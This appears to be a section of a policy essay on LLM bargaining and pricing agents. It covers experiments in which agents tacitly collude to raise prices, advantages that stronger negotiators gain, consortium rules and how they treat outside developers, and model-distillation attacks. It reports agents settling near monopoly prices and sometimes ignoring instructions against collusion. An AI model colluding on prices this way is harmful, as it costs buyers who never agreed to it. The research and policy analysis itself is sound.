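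In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, but the agents couldn't exchange messages. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Each item cost 1 to supply. The competitive price, at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone, was about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged about 1.92.

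The agents settled above the competitive price, and a few words in their instructions changed how far above. When the instructions included a statement that lower prices usually lead to more sales, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. When the agents were instead told not to undermine profitability, prices were higher and profits came close to the monopoly level.

Fish and colleagues then rewound the simulations to early rounds and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, or about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost as much. These effects are small, but they suggest that a norm against escalation could raise prices even if it was meant only to prevent pointless retaliation. The problem persists with stronger models. When the researchers repeated the main experiment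 with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, prices averaged 1.79.

Differences between agents can keep prices down. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents built on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. When both agents pursued long-run profit, they charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one pursued only short-run profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its competitor's past prices. Giving one agent a smaller model made almost no difference to the markup.

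A common rule could remove the differences between agents that helped buyers. A consortium might want agents to share records of past deals, or to all give the future the same weight, so they could trust each other's promises. In a market with few sellers, those changes might also make high prices easier to sustain.

Lee tested whether buyers benefit when competing sellers use different developers' models. Four sellers each used the cheapest model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, with its reasoning turned off or down. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. The table shows averages over 20 runs for some of the combinations of models. In the last column, 100% means buyers did as well as at the competitive price, and 0% means they did as badly as under a monopoly.

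| Sellers' agents | Average price | Buyers' gain over monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 21% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | −19% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 76% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −11% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | −1% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 94% |

Buyers did best in the market with one agent from each developer, although the evidence that it was less collusive than single-model markets was borderline once Lee allowed for the number of comparisons. A market with two Gemini and two Claude agents was as bad for buyers as a monopoly, and mixed markets as a group weren't significantly less collusive than single-model ones.

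The effect of a common rule on buyers therefore depends on which behaviour it spreads. Buyers would keep about three quarters of the benefit of competition if the rule made every seller's agent price like the DeepSeek model, but only a fifth if it made every agent price like the Claude model. The ranking may differ for the developers' strongest models.

When two Gemini agents faced two DeepSeek agents, the Gemini agents raised the price, but the DeepSeek agents gained more from it by charging slightly less (an average of 1.79, against 1.85). An association member could similarly profit from a norm against price wars by following it a little less strictly than everyone else.

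Telling agents not to collude may not be enough to protect buyers. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three remedies on pairs of agents built on DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in their instructions lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from their profits brought prices close to that level. Adding a third seller that priced at random worked best.

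*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a similar comparison. According to Lee, outside enforcement reduced collusion, while a ban in the agents' instructions didn't. But Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion, so the effect of a written ban may depend on the model.

Even a message format could affect prices. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers' agents colluded more when they could message one another. Yao and colleagues found that messages also helped agents avoid claiming the same resources, so a channel that prevents deadlock between two parties may also help them raise prices for a third party.

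### Stronger and weaker negotiators

Anthropic's Project Deal, the market where Claude agents traded employees' belongings, also tested what happens when one side has a better agent. Anthropic ran the market four times, with one run that counted and three for research, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, participants were randomly assigned either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

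Anthropic found that people with the stronger model got objectively better outcomes. The newsletter aianalyse puts the advantage at $2.68 more per item sold and $2.45 less per item bought, roughly an eighth of the average price of about $21.50 in the run that counted. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people with weaker agents didn't realise they were losing out, so a consortium that waited for complaints might never hear from them.

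In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When they paired a stronger and a weaker model from the same company, swapping buyer and seller changed the split by about 17 percentage points. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

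A model's general capability mattered less when it traded with other companies' models. Alibaba's top Qwen model was highly capable but kept only 27% of the gains when selling to other companies' models, while Google's top model kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. A developer can't assume that its agents will get the better deal just because they score well on other tasks.

Other experiments found large differences between models. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models bargained with simulated suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 captured 81% of the bargaining range, and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, captured 60%. Accepting the first quote would have captured 50%. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models won bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers, though the seller's model made more difference than the buyer's. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade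 with Private Information* (2026), stronger models won a steady share of the gains whether an item was cheap or expensive, while weaker models' shares varied more.

These differences affect which division rules a developer would prefer. In the folding bike example, the seller would accept as little as $50 and the buyer would pay up to $90, so there is $40 to divide. Suppose a strong agent wins 60% of it against a weaker one, roughly what a 17-point swing would imply if the two sides were otherwise equal. The strong agent would sell the bike for $74 or buy it for $66. A rule that fixed the price at the midpoint of $70 would cost the strong agent's customer $4 in either role.

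A stronger agent has the advantage in haggling whether it is buying or selling. A developer of strong models therefore has a reason to support rules on honesty and confirmation but leave the price to haggling, while a developer of weaker models would prefer a fixed formula for the price. This conflict remains even when developers serve both buyers and sellers.

Developers can also profit when agents haggle, because customers with basic models then have a reason to pay for better ones. If agents had to settle at the midpoint, an upgrade would no longer improve the price, though it might still help the customer find deals or avoid loss-making ones.

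Haggling can waste enough of the gains from a deal that even a strong developer would prefer an immediate even split. Models in Liang and Xu's experiments took about three rounds to agree, more than twice the theoretical benchmark. Under the penalties the researchers set for delay, this wasted between 21% and 34% of the possible gains. A strong agent would have to win between 63% and 76% of what remained to do better than with an immediate even split. But Liang and Xu chose those penalties as a stress test, and agents can exchange several offers in seconds, so a developer of strong models would probably still prefer haggling for everyday purchases.

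### Fallbacks, identity checks and certificates

A rule that fixes the price makes it obvious who gets what. Members could also tilt deals in their favour less obviously, through rules that look purely technical, such as those for what happens when talks fail.

Suppose the traveller would pay up to $200 for a room and the hotel would take $100. If failed talks mean no booking, the product formula sets the price at $150. Now suppose that after failed talks, a person completes the booking at the hotel's published rate of $180, and that doing so costs each side $10 in time. Without an agreement, the traveller would gain $10 and the hotel $70. The formula splits the remaining $20 equally, which makes the price $180. The new fallback has moved $30 from the traveller to the hotel, although the formula is the same.

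Members with many hotels as customers would benefit from this fallback, but they could also soundly argue that it prevents a dispute between agents from leaving someone without a room. To tell which motive explains the choice, researchers could compare it with a fallback in which a person completes the booking at the midpoint. If both prevented the same number of failed bookings, protecting travellers wouldn't explain why members chose the published rate. If hotels withdrew their rooms under the midpoint fallback, members would have a stronger case for the published rate.

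Tests that use only language models could miss the problem. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models selling an item mostly ignored how strong their own fallback was. Agents like these might settle on similar prices under either fallback, while a bargaining module that applied the formula would shift the price by the full $30.

Identity checks could also give members an advantage. A hotel has good reason to check whether an agent acts for the traveller and can pay. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes proposals for credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar capability, to protect people with weaker agents. But if a credential names the model, a seller with a strong agent could also use it to identify buyers with weaker ones. aianalyse reports that Opus sellers in Project Deal got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from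 Opus buyers. If credentials revealed the buyer's model, a seller's agent could aim for the higher price from the start.

Testers could check whether a stricter identity requirement is really about fraud by sending members' agents offers that differ only in the credential, with the payment already held by a third party. If the agents still refused non-members or quoted them higher prices, the risk of non-payment couldn't be the reason. The company's own agents would have to face the same test as everyone else's. The Cooperative AI Foundation includes this kind of impartiality among the traits it wants researchers to study. But if agents without the credential cancelled more bookings or sent more malicious instructions, members would have a sound reason to require it, provided their own agents had to show it too.

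The cost of certification could protect members' customers from competition. A $100,000 certificate would add one cent to the cost of each deal for a business that made 10 million deals, but $10 for one that made 10,000. If small shops left the market as a result, the remaining sellers might find it easier to keep prices high. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices were 3% above the competitive level with five sellers, 11% above it with four and 36% above it with three. The cost of certification would matter less if small shops could switch cheaply to an agent that someone else had already certified.

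Careful testing can be expensive, so a high fee doesn't prove self-interest. Members could publish the cost of each part of the test and the breaches it detects. If the consortium rejected a cheaper test that caught the same breaches, or if it exempted members' existing agents, keeping out competitors would be the more likely motive. If the cheaper test missed dangerous agents and the fee only covered costs, the safety reason would be convincing. The requirements should also depend on the stakes, since an agent that sells used bikes needs less testing than one that buys electricity for a city.

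### Customers on both sides and tests before adoption

Members can give a good reply to some of these suspicions by pointing out that their agents act for both buyers and sellers. In the example with one buyer, the rule against undercutting gives the shops $5 and costs the buyer $5. A developer that cared equally about all its customers would want the rule only if its agents acted for sellers more often than for buyers. With the second buyer, who drops out at the higher price, the developer would want the rule only if its agents acted for sellers more than 8/13 of the time, or about 62%.

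This gives many developers a reason to oppose rules that simply favour sellers. That reason is weaker if sellers bring in more revenue than buyers, as they might if a shop making thousands of sales pays far more for its agent than any shopper does. It also doesn't protect people with weak agents.

Members can also publish a draft rule and test its effect on third parties before adopting it. They could simulate markets with and without the rule, include non-members' agents, and report what happens to buyers as well as how often deals succeed. This needn't be expensive, since Garra's full set of experiments cost about $100 in model use. Bad results would be harder to explain away if the consortium committed in advance to dropping any rule that raised prices by more than a set amount.

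Small tests can mislead, however. When Lee mixed two Gemini agents with two GPT agents, collusion appeared to fall in the first ten runs but rise in ten more the next day. Testers would also have to try many versions of the agents' instructions, because changing a few words made such a difference in Fish and colleagues' experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that toy experiments with current models can't provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world.

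Researchers know the competitive price in a simulated market because they chose the demand formula, whereas nobody knows it so exactly for hotel rooms in a real city. Tests in simulated markets could therefore catch a rule that clearly harms buyers, but if a rule passed, members would still need to compare real prices before and after adopting it. Hotels and shops might not want to share their price data, especially if the rule had raised their profits.

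## What happens to open-weight and Chinese developers outside the body

Even if members' rules didn't raise prices, many of the agents that members' agents dealt with would come from developers that had no part in writing the rules. Those developers would have to decide whether their agents should follow the rules, and members would have to decide how to treat agents that didn't.

### Who is outside

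All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, Chinese companies that publish prominent open-weight models, don't belong to it. Anyone can modify an open-weight model and run an agent on it without telling the company that trained it.

Publishing weights doesn't rule a company out of the Frontier Model Forum. Meta was already publishing the weights of its Llama models when it joined. The Forum's membership criteria don't mention nationality. One criterion is awkward for open-weight developers, though. It requires a member's safety reviews to cover a model's whole lifecycle and be able to delay or suspend its deployment. A developer can delay publishing a model's weights, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

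A developer several months behind the leaders could still pass the Forum's capability test, but its agents might negotiate less well. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 gained far less from haggling than Claude Opus 4.7 did. This comparison covers only two models in one simulated market, but it suggests that some outsiders' customers may have weaker agents as well as no say in the rules.

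The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might start with a narrower group than the Forum. According to 李's account of the report in The Information, Meta and many open-model developers weren't expected to be in the first round of assessments. The Authority could cover them later if their models reached a capability threshold, which the Authority would also set. A developer left out at the start might then have to meet a standard it hadn't helped to write. 李 reports that some people fear this will create a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers.

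The table sets these two bodies beside CNA's list of the companies that met officials in December to discuss the White House accord.

| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | Planned Authority | December meeting on the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Members | Planning it | Attended |
| Meta | Member | Not expected in the first round of assessments | Attended |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Members | Undecided | Not listed |
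| Nvidia, SpaceX (which owns xAI) | Not members | Undecided | Attended |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | Not members | Undecided | Not listed |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have a firm place in all three columns. A rule written by the Forum or the Authority could therefore leave out some large American companies as well as the Chinese ones.

### How many deals a members' rule would cover

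It is hard to count how many agents a members' rule would bind, partly because open-weight models run on computers that their developers don't control. Suppose the rule binds 70% of agents and agents meet at random. It then binds both sides in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of deals, neither side in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and only one side in the remaining 42%.

| Share of agents bound by the rule | Both sides bound | One side bound | Neither side bound |
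|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

Even if the rule bound 90% of agents, nearly one deal in five would be between a bound agent and an unbound one. The rule would have to bind about 95% of agents to cover both sides in 90% of deals.

In practice, agents don't meet at random. If the rule bound 90% of sellers' agents but only 50% of buyers' agents, the overall share would still be 70%, assuming equal numbers of each. But half of all deals would now be mixed, and in nine tenths of those only the seller's agent would follow the rule. If members' agents and outsiders' agents traded in entirely separate markets, there would be no mixed deals. The effect on Chinese developers therefore depends on both how many agents they have and how often those agents trade with members' agents.

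### Following a rule without a vote

In mixed deals, members' agents could often impose a rule on dividing the gains. If they always insist on B, a buyer with an outsider's agent does best to accept 1, because holding out leaves it with nothing. Under S it would get 2. The rule therefore binds the outsider in practice, even though the outsider had no vote on it.

Torges makes the same point about developers. If one commits first and the other can see it, the second does best to follow. The outsider may follow a rule without realising it. Torges describes how developers might adjust their systems after failed interactions until the systems work well together, without understanding why the interactions failed. An outsider could train its agents to accept B only because agents that accepted it closed more deals.

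The rule doesn't hurt every outsider. When an outsider's agent is selling, its customer gets 4, just as a member's would. An outsider whose agents act for sellers more than a third of the time does better under B than under S. Outsiders whose customers are mostly buyers have the strongest complaint.

Outsiders could try to resist together. Suppose they have 30% of the agents, all of which insist on S with everyone, while members' agents insist on B. Every mixed deal then fails. Assuming random pairing, the standoff would have these effects:

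| Customer | Average payoff if outsiders accept B from members but use S among themselves | Average payoff in a standoff |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer with an outsider's agent | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Seller with an outsider's agent | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Buyer with a member's agent | 1 | 0.7 |
| Seller with a member's agent | 4 | 2.8 |

Everyone loses during a standoff, but outsiders' sellers lose most. Resistance makes more sense for outsiders that mostly serve buyers, because a buyer loses 1 on each failed deal with a member and gains 1 on each later deal if members give way. Separate Chinese standards that specified S could produce this kind of standoff, and governments could make it harder for either side to back down.

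Members could avoid a standoff by letting outsiders' agents use S. But a buyer dealing with a member's selling agent would then get 2 by using an outsider's agent and only 1 by using a member's. Many buyers would switch to outsiders, so members have a commercial reason to insist on B with everyone, even if they think outsiders have a fair complaint. Members could remove that reason by offering S to their own buyers too, but that would mean abandoning B.

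### Free-riding on costly promises

Outsiders do better than members when keeping the association's promise lowers an agent's own payoff. Suppose members' agents always cooperate in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other agent gets 0. If the 30% of agents outside the association always defect, members get an average of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and outsiders get 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1.

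A member that left would therefore gain about 1 per deal. If enough members left, the promise would collapse. A defector that meets only other defectors gets 1, so outsiders depend on the association they exploit.

In the folding bike example, members' selling agents would always hold the bike until Friday, while outsiders' buying agents would reserve several bikes and collect only the cheapest. Members would soon want to hold bikes only for buyers likely to turn up, so they would need a way to decide which outsiders to trust.

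### Three ways to treat outsiders' agents

Members' agents could cooperate with any agent that reciprocates, cooperate only with certified agents, or refuse to deal with outsiders. Under the first policy, a member's agent would cooperate in the first deal and then copy what the other agent did in the previous deal.

The table shows the member's payoffs from each policy, assuming that refusing to deal gives the member a payoff of 1, the same as mutual defection, and that members' agents also stop cooperating with a certified agent after it cheats.

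| Policy | One deal with an honest outsider | One deal with a cheat | Ten deals with an honest outsider | Ten deals with a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with agents that reciprocate | 3 | 0 | 30 | 9 |
| Require certification | 3 if certified, otherwise 1 | 1, or 0 if the cheat has a certificate | 30 if certified, otherwise 10 | 10, or 9 if the cheat has a certificate |
| Refuse to deal | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

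In a single deal, a member does better by cooperating with outsiders only if more than a third of them are honest. Over ten deals, it does better if more than one in 21 is honest, because it loses only 1 to each cheat but gains 20 from each honest outsider. Outsiders also have a reason to be honest, since an agent that always cheats gets 13 over ten deals and one that always cooperates gets 30.

Reciprocity is therefore a good policy for a shop and a supplier that trade every week, but it works less well for a traveller who books one room, or if a cheat can return under a new name. A lasting identity for the business behind the agent would help, and the business wouldn't need to reveal which developer's model it used.

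Reciprocity also needs a definition of cheating that outsiders can accept. If members treat insisting on S as cheating, they will punish agents for rejecting a rule they never agreed to. Members could instead punish only broken promises and false statements, and treat a dispute between B and S as a failed deal.

Certification helps most when agents have never dealt with each other, because a test can provide evidence before the first deal. But the developer of an open-weight model can get a certificate only for the version it published. A hotel chain that modifies the model needs a new test, even if its changes have nothing to do with bargaining. Members could make retesting easier by accepting results from any competent tester.

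If members ran 70% of all agents and refused to deal with outsiders, then under random pairing members would lose 30% of their potential deals and outsiders would lose 70% of theirs. This would put strong pressure on outsiders to join or follow the rules. If the rule bound fewer than half of all agents, members would lose a larger share of their deals than outsiders would.

A joint refusal could also break antitrust law, even if each company could lawfully refuse on its own. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a purchasing cooperative hadn't automatically broken the law by expelling a member. But it allowed for stricter treatment if such a group had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. An association whose members built 70% of agents might well fit that description.

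Members should be more cautious when they have more to lose. Suppose a buyer values the folding bike at $90 and pays $65 in advance. The buyer gains $25 if the seller is honest and loses $65 if the seller cheats, so the purchase is worth the risk only if the chance of getting the bike is above 65 ÷ 90, or about 72%. If a third party held the payment and the buyer lost only $2 worth of time when a deal failed, the required chance would fall to about 7%.

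Now suppose a city's electricity buyer could save $10,000 by dealing with an unfamiliar agent, but would lose $10 million if the supply failed. It should take the deal only if the agent is at least 99.9% reliable. The electricity buyer could reasonably require certification or even refuse the deal, whereas the bike buyer mainly needs someone to hold the money.

### What publishing the weights changes

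Open weights make a common rule harder to maintain. A developer could train its model to follow B or never bluff, but anyone who downloaded the model could train it to do otherwise. Businesses can also change a closed model's behaviour through instructions or a fine-tuning service, but its developer can refuse a request or withdraw access.

Yet the same openness could make promises easier to check. The other side can download the model and test how it behaves, although nobody can tell from the weights alone what it has promised. Oesterheld's tolerant program has to predict what its opponent would do, which is much easier with a copy of the opponent. If the agent also ran on hardware that could prove which model was in use, the other side could confirm it was dealing with the version it had tested.

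A modified copy would have a different fingerprint, so members' agents could make promises only to an approved version and treat every other version like an unknown closed model. People could still remove a norm, but they couldn't pass off the altered model as the original.

How much a copy of an agent reveals also depends on whether it includes the agent's instructions. A hotel with an exact copy of a traveller's agent, including its instructions, could run the negotiation thousands of times and discover the most the traveller would pay. Without the private instructions, the hotel would learn only how the model usually behaves, though it could still look for wording that made the model concede. A small, readable module that handled the commitment separately would reveal less.

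When two agents each commit to cooperate if the other does, it also isn't enough for only one agent's model to be open. Suppose an agent built on a DeepSeek model and a Claude agent make these commitments. Anthropic could study DeepSeek's published model, but DeepSeek couldn't study Claude's weights. If members demanded more proof from open-weight agents because people could modify them, outsiders could fairly ask for attestation of members' closed models too.

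None of the titles in the Frontier Model Forum's list of publications mentions open-weight models. The documents themselves may discuss them, but a bargaining rule would need to specify who may certify a modified model and what proof a closed model should offer in return.

### Distillation and information about Chinese developers

The Frontier Model Forum has paid more attention to outsiders that copy its members' models. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief the Forum dated 23 February 2026, covers distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. Companies often use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The Forum calls it adversarial when someone does it covertly, often in breach of the developer's terms of use.

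The Forum describes several ways to copy a model's abilities. One is to collect its step-by-step reasoning on hard problems and train another model on it. Another is to ask the model to correct draft reasoning and explain how it grades answers. A more elaborate method trains a separate program to distinguish the original model's answers from the copy's, then trains the copy until the program can no longer tell them apart.

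The Forum's main safety concern is that a distilled model may gain the original's capabilities without its safeguards. It warns that such a model can have strong coding skills but little or none of the original's safety training. The same could happen with bargaining if someone copied an agent's skill at haggling but left out the examples in which it kept a promise that was expensive to keep.

Distillation might also spread a norm. If a member's agent settled on B in every recorded deal, a model trained on those records might settle on B too. Torges suggests that systems could be compatible because they resemble one another, but warns that even the same training procedure can produce incompatible agents.

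The Forum's brief doesn't blame a particular country or company. But six weeks later, on 6 April, three Forum members (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet) announced plans to share information through the Forum about Chinese-linked industrial espionage, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). FDD, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, writes that the companies will work together to detect and publicly report attempts to steal their proprietary information.

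The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) reports in *AI Distillation Attacks* that Anthropic and OpenAI have both identified DeepSeek as carrying out such attacks. IAPS thinks industry defences are necessary but insufficient, partly because some of the copied models could have military applications. It also cites Anthropic's view that large-scale distillation still takes a lot of computing power, so export controls on chips could limit it.

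The accusers compete with DeepSeek and would benefit commercially if governments acted on their claims. That is a reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't make the security concern unreasonable, since a practice that hurts their business can also be dangerous.

Efforts to stop distillation could interfere with ordinary dealings between agents. The Forum acknowledges that each of these methods also has harmless uses, which makes abuse hard to detect. A travel company's agent might send a hotel's agent thousands of similar offers, and a tester might run hundreds of negotiations to look for bluffs. A developer could mistake either for an attempt to copy its model and cut off access. Bargaining messages probably reveal less about a model than detailed reasoning on scientific problems does, but a common rule would still need a way for legitimate customers and testers to appeal.

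### When exclusion is justified

Members have good security reasons to keep some developers out of some discussions. A company trying to copy members' models could evade detection more easily if it knew how they detect distillation. Details of an unrepaired flaw could help it attack their agents, and advance access to a secret test could help it train an agent to pass. Members may also worry that a government could force a developer to hand over what it learned. These concerns apply to any company with a record of hostile conduct, including an American one.

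Most reasons for excluding Chinese developers don't apply to the text of a bargaining rule. If agents everywhere are to know what "final offer" means, the definition has to be public. DeepSeek could comment on it without learning how OpenAI detects attacks, and Alibaba could submit evidence about how the rule affects buyers. The Agentic AI Foundation already includes a Chinese company, Ant Group, in its work on technical standards.

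In *Information Sharing*, the Frontier Model Forum aims to develop its arrangements to support collaboration beyond its members. It could keep threat reports confidential while letting outsiders join a separate group on bargaining. That group would need the power to change a draft, since outsiders on the less favoured side would otherwise still have to follow B without a vote.

The accusations against DeepSeek also have limited relevance to the agents that use its models. If DeepSeek broke its competitors' terms of use, they have some reason to doubt its promises. But a small hotel in Brazil may have downloaded the model because it was cheap, and DeepSeek's conduct is weak evidence of whether the hotel will honour a booking. The hotel's own record, or a payment held by a third party, would be a better reason to trust it. Members would have a stronger reason to refuse the hotel's agent if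 the model might contain a hidden flaw that lets an attacker control it. They should then be able to identify the affected version and restore access once the hotel has replaced it.
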